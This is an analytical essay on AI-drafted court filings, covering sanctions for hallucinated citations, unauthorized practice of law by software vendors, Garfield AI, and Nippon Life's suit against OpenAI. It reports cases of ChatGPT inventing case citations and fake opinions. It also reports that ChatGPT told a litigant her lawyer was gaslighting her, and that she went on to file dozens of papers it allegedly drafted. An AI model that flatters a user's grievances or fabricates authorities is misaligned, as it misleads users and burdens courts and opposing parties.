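Lawyers now fare worse on the whole than self-represented users. Vaquill AI found that of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 (27%) record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 (20%) record a professional sanction. The largest payment was $110,204.38. In the 100 entries above, two Alabama lawyers had to pay $55,597 and $35,603. These sums often include the opponent's legal fees, so they depend on how much work the false citations caused as well as how badly the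 lawyer behaved.

The gap makes sense, since lawyers have training, paid databases and a professional duty to check. Judges can also refer lawyers to their licensing body. Laypeople have no license, so judges have fewer options between a warning and a dismissal. That may be one reason dismissals were more common among the self-represented litigants in the table. Another is that judges hesitate to make a client lose a case because of a lawyer's mistake, whereas a self-represented litigant made the mistake personally.

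New York's state judges distinguish between lawyers and people without lawyers mostly through fines. In the year to February 2026, they dealt with false citations in at least 13 cases, six of them involving people without lawyers. They weren't imposing big fines on the non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

### Do sanctions deter people who file once?

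A sanction can't improve the future filings of someone who goes to court only once in their life. It might still deter other people, but only if they hear about it. Lawyers learn about sanctions from the legal press and training courses, but someone who got a summons last week probably doesn't.

Monetary sanctions are also hard to calibrate for people with little money. A person who could pay neither $1,000 nor $10,000 may find the larger order no more frightening than the smaller one, while a $500 order could take another person's rent for the month. Dismissal threatens plaintiffs regardless of income, but it does the most harm to those with good claims, since those with hopeless cases would have lost anyway.

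A self-represented user's chance of having to pay a penalty is tiny. If the share of entries from 2026 is the same for America as worldwide, about 500 of the 885 self-represented American entries date from that year. Shah and Levy counted 41,490 federal cases with a self-represented party in fiscal year 2025. If 18% of those involved AI drafting, that makes about 7,500 cases. Even if all 500 entries came from a group that size, each person's chance of ending up in the database would be about 7%. Only 6% of the people in the table faced an order or recommendation to pay, so the chance of paying would be about 0.4%. With a $10,000 penalty, the expected cost would be around $40.

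This crude estimate probably overstates the risk, because many of the entries come from state courts and self-represented people probably use AI more than 18% of the time. The risk is much higher for someone whose brief is full of invented cases and whose opponent has a lawyer to check them. But for the average user, the expected penalty is too small to justify the time it takes to check twelve citations.

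Liu and colleagues call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied" and note that filings with invented citations have kept increasing despite them. This doesn't quite prove that sanctions fail, because far more people now use AI, and there might have been even more false citations without penalties. The 1,264 entries from 2026 amount to roughly 1,600 a year, at least 1.7 times the number from 2025. The share of federal complaints that Shah and Levy's detector flagged also rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 10.5% to 18%. The number of false citations that courts caught therefore seems to have grown about as fast as AI use, which gives no sign that sanctions or better models have made users more careful. But judges are probably also looking harder for false citations, which could hide an improvement.

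Lawyers are the better test of whether sanctions deter, since they file repeatedly and have the most to lose. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *Mata* and the five-figure penalties that followed have not stopped the increase, so a $500 fine in Oklahoma is unlikely to deter a tenant in Ohio.

A warning doesn't always deter even the person who gets it. The Nevada litigant who cited the nonexistent *Graham v. Nyquist* did so in *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, and a court order discussed the citation in April 2025. Charlotin lists four fabricated cases from a self-represented litigant in the same lawsuit a year later, which led to a warning. Four of the 65 self-represented entries have a "(2)" after the name, apparently because the case was already in the database. Courts struck papers filed by two of those litigants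 and warned the other two.

Sanctions therefore make the most sense for people who repeat their errors after a clear warning. For someone filing for the first time, an order to attach a copy of every case they cite would probably prevent more errors than a fine.

### Was trusting the agent a reasonable inquiry?

The man in the student loan case was less involved in his filing than Brownfield was. Brownfield knew that he was filing a motion, but this man's agent filed an answer that the man had never opened.

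The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar situation involving a lawyer in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore had not investigated properly before accusing a film company and others of forging his client's signature, and the trial court imposed a $100,000 sanction. The justices held that LeFlore's law firm could not also be liable, because the duty to check a filing belongs to the person who signs it. A lawyer can't leave the check to "some trusted subordinate," since signing means that he "personally has applied his own judgment."

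The rule changed in 1993, and law firms are now usually held responsible along with the signer. But the drafters kept the principle that signers can't delegate their duty to check a filing, and *Business Guides* had already applied that duty to parties. If a lawyer can't leave the checking to a trusted human assistant, it is hard to see how a layperson could leave all of it to software.

Whether filing an unread paper violates the rule depends mostly on what the paper contains. The old rule made signers certify that they had read the paper, but the current one doesn't. So failing to read an answer isn't clearly a violation if everything in it turns out to be sound, although judges have sometimes disagreed about filers who made no inquiry and happened to be right.

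The man's mistaken admission probably doesn't violate Rule 11, but suppose the agent had instead denied he ever took out the loan. He knows he did, and he could have caught the false denial by reading one page. An agent has less information about his life than he does, so relying on it for those facts is almost never reasonable.

If the agent had filed a motion that cited an invented case, the user would be in Brownfield's position but would have taken even less care, and a judge would very likely find a violation. The amount of the sanction might still be small if he admitted the mistake at once. He would have a better defense if the agent had cited a real case that a later court overruled, since checking might not have revealed the problem.

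The best argument for trusting the agent is that the standard depends on the circumstances, and the tools are improving. Nobody expects a taxpayer to recheck the arithmetic of tax software. If an agent had a published record of almost no false citations and gave its user a link to every case, a judge might one day accept that relying on it was reasonable. No such figures exist yet for American case law, and a vendor's promise isn't a substitute. Courts also have a practical reason to resist. A client who relies on a lawyer is safe from Rule 11 fines for bad legal arguments because the lawyer answers for them, but when a user relies on an agent, no one else has signed the filing and can answer for it.

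Sanctions under a court's inherent power generally require bad faith, and trusting software too much is careless but not dishonest. That changes if the user has reason to know better. Judge Castel based his finding of bad faith in *Mata* partly on "conscious avoidance," which means deliberately not finding out. A litigant who has already been warned once about invented cases, and still lets the agent file papers she doesn't open, would be much closer to conscious avoidance.

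A self-represented user who is ordered to show cause could make things worse by letting the agent write her response. When the cases ChatGPT supplied in *Mata* were questioned, it produced the text of fake opinions, and Kimmel's explanation about editing errors didn't help him. The judge wants to know what the user did to check the filing, and if she did nothing, it is better for her to write that herself.

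## When software practises law without a licence

The ban on the unauthorized practice of law applies to whoever helps with a court paper, while sanctions fall on the person who signed it. US states forbid anyone without a law license from giving another person legal advice or representing them. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, report that offenders risk steep fines and, in some places, a felony conviction. The woman in the debt case can write her own answer with whatever help she likes, because the ban doesn't cover people who act for themselves. It is less clear whether a vendor breaks the law when its chatbot tells her which defenses to raise.

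### What the ban covers

For much of the 1800s, many states let almost anyone practice law. Kalish notes that an 1842 New Hampshire law gave the right to every citizen over 21, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Early bans elsewhere targeted unlicensed people who represented others in court. Late in the century, corporations began doing legal paperwork without lawyers, which gave lawyers a more powerful competitor. Illinois still has a statute on unlicensed persons from the mid-1800s and one on corporations from 1917. The ban has therefore protected lawyers' business as well as their clients, as people who want to relax it often point out.

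The usual reason for letting people represent themselves but not others is that a litigant who makes a mistake in her own case harms mainly herself, while an ignorant or dishonest helper can harm someone else. The restriction applies whether or not the helper charges, so even a friend who advises her for free can break the law.

States define the practice of law differently, but most of them distinguish general information from help with one person's case. New York's highest court ruled in 1967 that a self-help book on estates was legal, although it contained sample forms and advice on filling them out. In *The Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), Florida's Supreme Court made a similar distinction for Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service that prepared divorce papers. She could sell blank forms and type what her customers had written on them, but she could not tell them which forms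 they needed, how best to fill them out or where to file them.

A vendor can therefore usually supply a form or copy down a user's answers, but it takes a risk when its software makes choices, gives advice or drafts text for that user's case. The table applies this distinction to the four degrees of delegation.

| Degree | Probably allowed | Probably the practice of law |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Typing her answers onto the court's form | Picking her defenses or writing her motion |
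| Form-filling | Copying names and the case number into the court's website | Choosing the court or the type of case |
| Submission | Uploading a document she has chosen and approved | Deciding whether and when to file it |
| Case-running | Forwarding the court's notices to her | Deciding how to answer each motion |

The legal risk depends more on whether the software makes legal decisions than on how much of the work it does. A chatbot that chooses a litigant's defences may be practising law without a licence even if it never touches the court's website, while an agent that only uploads a finished document is acting as a courier. Running a case counts as practising law almost everywhere, since deciding what to file next is most of what a litigator does.

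All of this assumes that software can practise law. Curl and colleagues conclude that the status of AI tools is unclear. New York's bar association has warned that chatbots "hover on the line," while some researchers reply that an AI system isn't a person and so can't exercise legal judgment, or that it merely provides information, like a court's paper guide. The first argument doesn't help vendors much, because the company that runs the software is a legal person and a court can treat the software's work as the company's. The comparison with a paper guide works for a question like "what is a summons?" but less well once the chatbot has read the woman's bank statements and told her that the company suing her filed too late.

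### Quicken, Ziinet and LegalZoom

In the late 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 forms for wills, leases and other documents. It asked the user questions and adapted the form to the answers, and its box carried a picture of a Harvard law professor. A Texas committee that polices the unauthorized practice of law sued, and in January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas barred Parsons from selling the program in the state. He reasoned that the program went beyond a book of forms because it claimed to select the right document, customized it and made the result seem reliable in a way that could mislead the user.

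Within months of the ruling against Parsons, the Texas legislature amended the definition of legal practice to exclude making or selling books, forms and software, including through a website, as long as the product carries a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit then vacated the ruling.

The amendment still helps anyone who offers a drafting chatbot in Texas, since nearly all such chatbots could carry that notice. It may be less useful for an agent that runs a case. The legislature was thinking of products that a customer takes home, and a company whose servers answer motions for six months looks more like a service provider.

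In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a company that sold access to a web program for preparing bankruptcy petitions. Jayson Reynoso had paid $219 to use the site, Ziinet, for 60 days. The company described it as an expert system that knew the law and told customers they no longer needed to study it. The program used Reynoso's answers to fill in his petition, deciding where to put the information, choosing the exemptions that would let him keep property, and supplying the legal citations for them. The company argued that it had only sold him software. The court held that the company had prepared his petition and had practiced law without a license under California's rules, because the program offered "personalized — albeit automated — counsel."

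That ruling is the best precedent against a vendor whose agent picks a user's defenses. But the judges relied on a combination of features of the business, including its boasts about expertise, and didn't decide that every program of this kind is illegal.

LegalZoom sells legal documents online. Customers who had bought a will and the papers for setting up a company sued it in Missouri. It had advertised that it took over once a customer "answer[ed] a few simple online questions," as Curl and colleagues recount. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), the federal judge had no objection to the site's blank forms, but she was troubled by the service that turned a customer's questionnaire answers into a finished document. She found this hardly different from a lawyer interviewing a client and then drafting. She reasoned that the company's computer could do this only because a person had programmed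 it with principles of Missouri law. She refused to end most of the case before trial, and LegalZoom settled, agreeing to compensate customers and change its business.

South Carolina's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2014, when it accepted a referee's conclusion that LegalZoom's service was legal there. The software entered the customer's information word for word into a standard form, as a typist would.

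Both decisions are awkward to apply to a language model. Nobody programmed ChatGPT with a rule that a certain answer calls for a certain clause, so a vendor could argue that no person made the legal choice the Missouri judge worried about. But the vendor could not claim to be a mere typist, because a model writes its own sentences. If Joe Thomas's agent wrote his complaint against Meta from a general request, it did far more than LegalZoom's questionnaire. A court that cares about protecting customers would probably worry more about the agent, since a lawyer could have reviewed LegalZoom's templates in advance.

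None of these cases settles the question for AI, because the ruling against Parsons no longer stands, *Reynoso* depended on its facts and *Janson* ended in a settlement. The lawsuits have continued. Curl and colleagues list a 2015 settlement with North Carolina's bar, a 2017 suit by trademark lawyers in California and a 2024 class action in New Jersey, all involving LegalZoom. The first suit to argue that a general chatbot practised law without a licence, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, is pending in Illinois.

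### Duties without a license: bankruptcy petition preparers

Bankruptcy law has a separate system for paid helpers, and *Reynoso* applied it to software. Since 1994, a federal statute, 11 U.S.C. § 110, has regulated "bankruptcy petition preparers," meaning people or companies paid to prepare a document for filing in a bankruptcy case. The definition excludes the debtor's lawyer and the lawyer's staff. The statute doesn't require preparers to hold a licence or pass an exam, but they must follow a list of rules, most of which would be easy to apply to an AI vendor.

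| Rule for preparers | Effect on an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Sign the document and add a name, address and identifying number | The court would know that the vendor's software had prepared it |
| Tell the customer in writing, before starting, that the preparer isn't a lawyer | The agent would show a notice and get the user's signature |
| Disclose the fee, which the court can reduce | The vendor would have to put a price on each document |
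| Never sign for the debtor | The agent could not type the user's name on the signature line |
| Never collect the court's filing fee | The user would have to pay the court directly |
| Never give legal advice, including whether to file for bankruptcy | The agent could do little more than type |

A preparer can be fined up to $500 for each violation. The customer can also recover her losses, her lawyer's fees, and the greater of $2,000 or twice what she paid. Someone who paid $219, as Reynoso did, could therefore claim at least $2,000, about nine times the price. This makes a small case worth bringing, when ordinary damages would often be too low to justify it.

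The first rule on the list would be especially useful for AI filings. If Jesse Andre's motion had named its preparer, for instance, Judge Oliver would not have had to search so long for its author.

The rule against advice is much less attractive, because it expressly stops preparers from discussing the questions that matter most to the debtor, such as which type of bankruptcy to choose and whether she will be able to keep her home. A chatbot that refused to answer them would protect its vendor more than it protected her. The statute also leaves in force state bans on practising law without a licence, so following its rules doesn't protect a preparer who practises law.

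It also covers only preparers who work for compensation, so free tools fall outside it. It is unclear whether a general $20 subscription counts as payment for a petition the subscriber asks for. A version for AI filings in other courts would have to settle that, and would do more good if it kept the identification and damages rules but allowed advice.

### Upsolve's free-speech case

The legality of the ban is also in dispute. Upsolve, a nonprofit that offers free online education about debt and bankruptcy, has argued since January 2022 that New York's ban violates its freedom of speech. It wants to train people who aren't lawyers, including the Rev. John Udo-Okon, to advise New Yorkers whom debt collectors have sued.

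New York has a one-page answer form where these defendants tick their defenses. Some defenses are plain, such as "It is not my debt," but most people don't understand others, such as "laches" (an unfair delay in suing). Upsolve wrote a 12-page guide for its advocates, with questions to ask about each defense and the answers that mean the client should tick the box. The advocates would work for free, keep clients' information confidential and send harder cases to legal aid.

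A federal judge let the program go ahead in 2022, but the Second Circuit withdrew that permission in September 2025. The court agreed that the ban restricts speech when someone gives legal advice, but found that the ban doesn't depend on what the speech says. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, a mid-level test that requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

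The case went back to a trial judge, Kaplan (2026), who found in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* that the ban passes intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that New York forbids only advice to a specific person about that person's problem, so Upsolve could put its whole guide online or hand it out as a pamphlet. People who want to advise individuals can get a license, or complete two semesters of law school and join an approved program that lawyers supervise. He accepted that New York could probably protect clients with less training than it demands, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the state to choose the least restrictive rule. It also didn't matter whether Upsolve's own advocates would give good advice, because the test concerns such advice in general.

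Kaplan dismissed the case without hearing any evidence. The Institute for Justice (2026), whose lawyers represent Upsolve, objects that on this view no evidence could show that a licensing law restricts too much speech. The objection is fair, since Kaplan himself wrote that "no amount of extrinsic evidence" could make the licensing requirements unreasonable. Yet relevant evidence would be easy to collect. By one set of estimates in his opinion, people sued over debts lose by default in 60 to 95% of cases, so even mediocre advice might leave them better off than none. A court could ask whether people advised by trained volunteers do worse than people who get no advice.

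On March 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the September 2025 decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day, it ruled in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a challenge to Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors by licensed counselors. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Round Up* (2026), the justices reversed the lower court, which had ruled for Colorado.

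Upsolve has appealed again and relies on *Chiles*. In *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants*, Shapiro (2026) argues that *Chiles* undermines an earlier Second Circuit decision on therapists' licenses, on which Kaplan relied heavily. Shapiro adds that the Second Circuit only sometimes demands evidence under intermediate scrutiny and should do so consistently. The Cato Institute also backs the appeal in *Upsolve v. James* (2026). The case was pending in June, and no decision seems to have followed.

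The point about evidence seems stronger than the one about *Chiles*. Colorado's law barred counselors from trying to change a client's sexuality but let them support it, so it favored one view. New York's ban, by contrast, applies whether the volunteer tells a debtor to fight or to pay.

When applied to software, Kaplan's line may be hardest on the most careful provider. Suppose Upsolve publishes its guide, and the woman, now living in New York, pastes it into ChatGPT with her bank statements and asks which boxes to tick. She gets nearly the same advice that the volunteers can't give. Upsolve has only published a pamphlet, and OpenAI can argue that it offers a general tool and has no client. If Upsolve built the guide into its own chatbot to advise people on their answers, it would look much more like the organized advice service that Kaplan found risky. Yet experts in consumer law have reviewed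 Upsolve's guide, while nobody has reviewed the advice a general chatbot will give her.

### Garfield AI, a licensed law firm run on software

England offers the option of giving a vendor permission, with conditions, rather than arguing about whether it needs permission. Anyone there may give legal advice, but Parliament has reserved only a few activities for authorized people and firms, such as conducting litigation, which includes starting a claim.

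Garfield AI needs authorization because it starts claims. It takes businesses' claims for debts of £10,000 or less through the small claims court. Philip Young, a commercial litigator in London, had the idea because his brother-in-law, a plumber, had customers who didn't pay. He built the system with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, approved Garfield AI in 2025 as the first firm to provide services purely through AI. The review took eight months, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

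Under two conditions reported by the Law Gazette, the software can't propose case law, which removes the main source of hallucinated citations, and it can't take any step that the client hasn't approved. The SRA also checked how the firm would review its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as head of legal practice.

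A user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor appears solvent, then offers a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The user reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out. If the debtor doesn't pay, the system can prepare a claim, request a default judgment, respond to a defence and assemble the documents for trial, with the user's approval at each stage.

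Garfield also submits documents itself. Young explains in *Garfield Law*, a podcast interview from the American Arbitration Association, that the software sends claim forms straight to the county court through a data connection the court provides, and receives data back. This is the clearest known example of software filing court papers for people who would otherwise have no lawyer. It differs from an agent using a borrowed password because the court built the connection for this purpose and a regulated firm is responsible for what is sent through it.

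Garfield's best-known case is that of Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant whose client owed her about £7,000. Garfield wrote the letter before claim, the claim, the response to the client's counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. The case depended on an oral agreement. After a three-hour hearing on May 14, 2026, a judge at Wandsworth County Court awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. The press did not report the win until June. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* notes that the judgment is unreported and that there is no public sign of an appeal.

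Reports differ on how much lawyers did. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that not "a single lawyer" oversaw the pre-trial work, for which Taquidir paid around £400. But Young, describing the firm's process before the trial, wrote that a qualified solicitor "checks each document before it is sent," and he was then that solicitor, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. Young is a better source on his own firm than Robbie, and his statement fits what the regulator requires. He had said in 2025 that he would eventually check only a sample of documents, so he may not have read every paper in this case, but a lawyer was supervising the work and accountable for it.

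Taquidir decided not to represent herself at trial, so Young got names of junior barristers from a set of chambers he knew. She chose Dominic Li, who argued the case. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* quotes him as calling advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise." The software did most of the drafting, but Taquidir also had a supervising solicitor and a barrister, which most self-represented litigants don't.

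One win is little evidence of how good Garfield's documents are. A Channel 4 documentary tested it against a trainee solicitor on a builder's claim for £4,500. The trainee took four hours, which would have cost £1,080 with tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. A senior lawyer who didn't know which papers were whose preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and thought a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder would still have chosen Garfield, and he was probably right, because £1,080 is almost a quarter of what he was claiming.

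Garfield says it has started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved over £500,000, but these figures don't show how many claims would have been paid after an ordinary letter. Young says that letters before action resolve 70 to 80% of disputes, and that debtors defend only 2 to 5% of claims that reach court. If those rates apply to Garfield's cases, most end without an opponent challenging its drafting.

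It is also unclear how well the supervision would scale. Young told Legal Futures that he would hire more solicitors if Garfield produced more documents than he could check. Defended claims take the longest to check, so the cost would depend largely on how many debtors contest the claims against them. Checking only a sample would be cheaper, but some clients would then file documents that no lawyer had read.

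Young says that a business needs authorization to do what Garfield does, and the register shows that the firm has it. He also argues that Garfield's software can't conduct litigation because it isn't a person under the relevant statute. He was responding to *Mazur*, in which an English court ruled that people without authorization can only support an authorized person in conducting litigation. Taken alone, his argument would let any unregulated vendor do the same work. The sensible reading of both statements is that the firm conducts the litigation and the software is its tool.

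Some of the earlier caution remains on Garfield's website. When the Law Gazette asked the site's chat assistant why it had become a lawyer, the assistant replied that it wasn't one and couldn't give legal advice.

A second firm, Lawfairy, has since received approval in England. In its first completed consumer case, a Swiss national got a UK visa (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*).

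### What states could do with the ban

One option is to enforce the existing ban against AI vendors. The main argument is that people can't easily judge legal work, even afterwards, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a good provider. Curl and colleagues make this point about human lawyers, and it applies at least as well to a fluent chatbot. New York is the state to watch, because of Upsolve's case and because its legislators have considered a bill on chatbots that give professional advice. But under enforcement, many people would get nothing in place of the chatbot. Enforcement would also work best against small companies that advertise legal help, while people could still ask general chatbots the same questions.

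A state can instead exempt software that meets conditions. Texas requires little more than a notice, which is easy for providers to supply but doesn't protect customers who don't read it. North Carolina adopted a stricter exemption in 2016 for websites that turn a customer's answers into a legal document. A lawyer licensed in the state must have reviewed every template, including each part that might appear in the finished document. The provider also can't disclaim liability or make customers bring their disputes in another state.

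The liability condition would suit AI agents, because a vendor that has to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. The template condition would not work for them, because a language model has no fixed set of sentences for a lawyer to approve in advance. Legislators would have to replace it with a condition a model can meet, such as one based on published error rates on a standard test.

England licenses the provider, and a few American states have moved toward that approach. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* names Utah and Arizona as states opening up to new kinds of legal providers, including technology-based ones. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court started a "sandbox" in which it can let approved companies offer otherwise forbidden services while it collects data on complaints. It later extended the sandbox to August 2027. Since 2021, Arizona has let non-lawyers own law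 firms, as long as each firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance. An AI company could use that structure much as Garfield uses its English licence.

Since 2024, Colorado has licensed paraprofessionals, who have less training than lawyers, to handle some family law matters. Alaska lets trained legal aid workers who aren't lawyers help clients with certain problems. These programs authorize humans, so they don't directly help a software vendor, but they weaken the claim that protecting the public requires a full law degree.

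No state seems to have approved a firm quite like Garfield. Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association and used to be Michigan's chief justice, told Young she knew of no US jurisdiction "ready to approve a solution like this." Utah's sandbox is probably the closest, because it was designed with software providers in mind.

The most radical option is to drop the ban on unlicensed practice outside court and rely on the law of fraud and negligence to deal with bad advice. England largely does this already. Arizona came close by accident, because its statute on unauthorized practice lapsed in the mid-1980s and its Supreme Court didn't adopt a replacement until 2003. Supporters can point out that neither place became notorious for ruined clients, though this isn't a careful comparison.

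This option would change less for court filings than it seems to. A chatbot could freely tell the woman whether she has a defense, but the answer she files is a court document, and a state that kept its ban for court work could still bar an agent from drafting and filing it. Similarly, in England, Garfield needs a license for its claims but not for its reminder letters.

A reasonable compromise would allow software to advise and draft if its vendor accepted liability and put its name on the papers. Only agents that run cases would need a licence. Judges would know from the vendor's name where a paper came from, and the licence would apply where users are least likely to catch a mistake. But a vendor facing unlimited liability for a free chatbot might stop it from answering legal questions, so a legislature would probably have to cap the damages for small errors.

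Curl and colleagues doubt that relaxing the ban would by itself make it cheaper for clients to get the results they want. In a dispute, both sides can use AI to produce more documents, and each then has to answer the other's. They cite the digitization of documents as a precedent, since it made searching easier but litigation stayed expensive. This is a good reason to expect limited gains in hard-fought cases. It is less persuasive for debt suits, where most defendants lose because they never respond, and filing a single page on time would make a difference.

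## Claims against the companies that make the agents

Even a vendor that is allowed to give legal help can face claims from people who lost money because of what its software wrote. A user might lose her case, or her opponent might spend thousands of dollars answering pointless motions. The best-known claim so far comes from an opponent, an insurer that is suing OpenAI over dozens of court papers that a woman wrote with ChatGPT.

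### A settled case reopened with ChatGPT

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, the freight company Nippon Express. The insurer accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, but stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She hired lawyers and sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. The insurer paid her an undisclosed sum, she released all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case for good.

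Most of what is known about what happened next comes from Nippon Life's (2026) complaint against OpenAI. A year after the settlement, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she thought it rested on errors and wanted to reopen the case. He replied on January 7, 2025, that there had been no errors and that the case was over. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said yes, and she fired her lawyers.

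On January 22 she filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. She argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had seen the terms too late. The motion relied on the right rule and met that rule's one-year deadline with two days to spare. The judge denied it three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit."

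By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that lawsuit. Over the next year she filed 30 more papers in the old case and 57 in the new one, all allegedly written with ChatGPT. (Nippon counts 58 in the new case, but it lists one request twice.) Some were plainly improper. For example, she issued a subpoena in the old case, which was closed, giving Nippon five days to hand over records about its surveillance of her. When a judge gave Nippon's lawyer, Justin Wax Jacobs, more time because he had been hurt in an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries. Wax Jacobs is now one of the lawyers suing OpenAI.

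One of her papers cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina about arbitration. The volume and page in the citation belong to a Tennessee case about overtime pay. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it summarized the case and gave the same citation. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* about arbitration in 2011, so the model probably added invented details to a real case name.

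Nobody has proved these allegations in court, but Nippon is probably right that ChatGPT wrote the papers. Dela Torre described ChatGPT in a filing as a tool designed for people like her, and one of her papers has the same scales-of-justice icon that appeared in ChatGPT's answers to Nippon.

### Nippon's three claims

Nippon sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, about $3,400 for each paper, and $10 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages would be 33 times its loss. The U.S. Supreme Court has suggested that few punitive awards of ten times the loss or more should stand, so even a complete win might bring less than $3 million in punitive damages. Nippon also wants orders barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practicing law in Illinois. The second order could matter more than the money, because ChatGPT might have to stop drafting court papers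 for anyone in the state.

To win on interference with a contract, Nippon must prove that OpenAI knew about a valid settlement, that it intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, and that this caused a loss. But Dela Torre already wanted to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT. Nippon can reply that she might have given up when her lawyer refused. OpenAI could also argue that she didn't break the contract. She had promised to dismiss the first case, which she did, and to release her claims. A release normally gives the other side a defense if she sues, but it is different from a promise never to sue.

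Nippon relies on a case about Glider, a program that played *World of Warcraft* for its users in breach of the game's terms. The comparison is weak because Glider's maker built it to do exactly what the contract forbade, while OpenAI built a general chatbot and could have learned of this settlement only from what one user typed. Even in the Glider case, the appeals court sent the interference claim back for trial.

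The claim for abuse of process requires an ulterior motive and an improper use of the court's powers. As the National Law Review points out, a court can decide this claim without deciding whether software can practice law. But Illinois courts interpret abuse of process narrowly, and filing a lawsuit out of malice isn't enough by itself. The subpoena fits the claim best because it was an attempt to use the court's power to extract documents. Nippon must also show that OpenAI is liable for Dela Torre's conduct, and the decisions it cites on helpers' liability come from outside Illinois. A helper is normally liable only if it knows what the other person is doing. Nippon thinks Dela Torre wanted revenge, but someone who sincerely believed that her lawyers had cheated her might have filed many of the same papers.

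Nippon's best argument on causation is that a layperson with injured hands could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. This is slightly at odds with the insurer's decision to cut off her benefits because it thought she had recovered, and Nippon is careful to write that she "purportedly" has these ailments.

The strongest part of the claim that OpenAI practiced law without a license is ChatGPT's alleged conduct, because Illinois defines the practice of law to include preparing court papers for others and advising them on the law. Pierga thinks a human who had assessed Dela Torre's situation and helped draft her filings would probably have broken the rules. The legal difficulties are whom the law covers and what an opposing party can recover.

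Nippon sued under Illinois's older statute, which requires a "person" to have a license. Illinois statutes generally use "person" to include companies such as OpenAI, though Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* treats what the word covers as the central legal question. Kalish points out that Nippon didn't use the 1917 statute on corporations, which fits much better. Nippon may be able to fix this mistake by asking to amend its complaint.

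An opponent seems to have a weaker claim to damages for unlicensed practice. The statute treats a violation as contempt of court, and the ban exists mainly to protect clients. Dela Torre, whose role here is closest to a client's, has praised ChatGPT in her filings.

### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill," and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT to do it. It also said that whether she "made appropriate arguments is a question of her actions."

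The argument about the litigant's own actions is strong, because she chose to file each paper and the judges in her cases could sanction her. The argument about legal knowledge is less convincing because, as Nippon notes, the product has passed the bar exam.

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. The terms may help show that OpenAI didn't intend anyone to rely on a chatbot instead of a lawyer. But Nippon never agreed to them, so Dela Torre's acceptance can't waive Nippon's rights.

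Nippon alleges that OpenAI was complicit because, until October 29, 2025, its terms of use didn't forbid people to use ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Soon after that date, OpenAI said publicly that the ban wasn't new. A ban in the terms does little if the chatbot keeps drafting motions for anyone who asks. Federal evidence rules also generally stop a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove fault, so that companies aren't afraid to fix problems.

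In July, Forrest and Caravello reported in *Containment and Counsel* that the motion was on hold while the court considered a request to reassign the case. The motion was still undecided on October 9, 2026, and no ruling seems to have appeared since.

### Can software know or intend anything?

The claims for interference and abuse of process both depend on the defendant's state of mind. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts likely text and so can't know about a settlement or intend for anyone to break it. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, because it also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. OpenAI's two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a legal textbook can help people without knowing anything. But unlike a textbook, ChatGPT can read a lawyer's email and call it manipulative.

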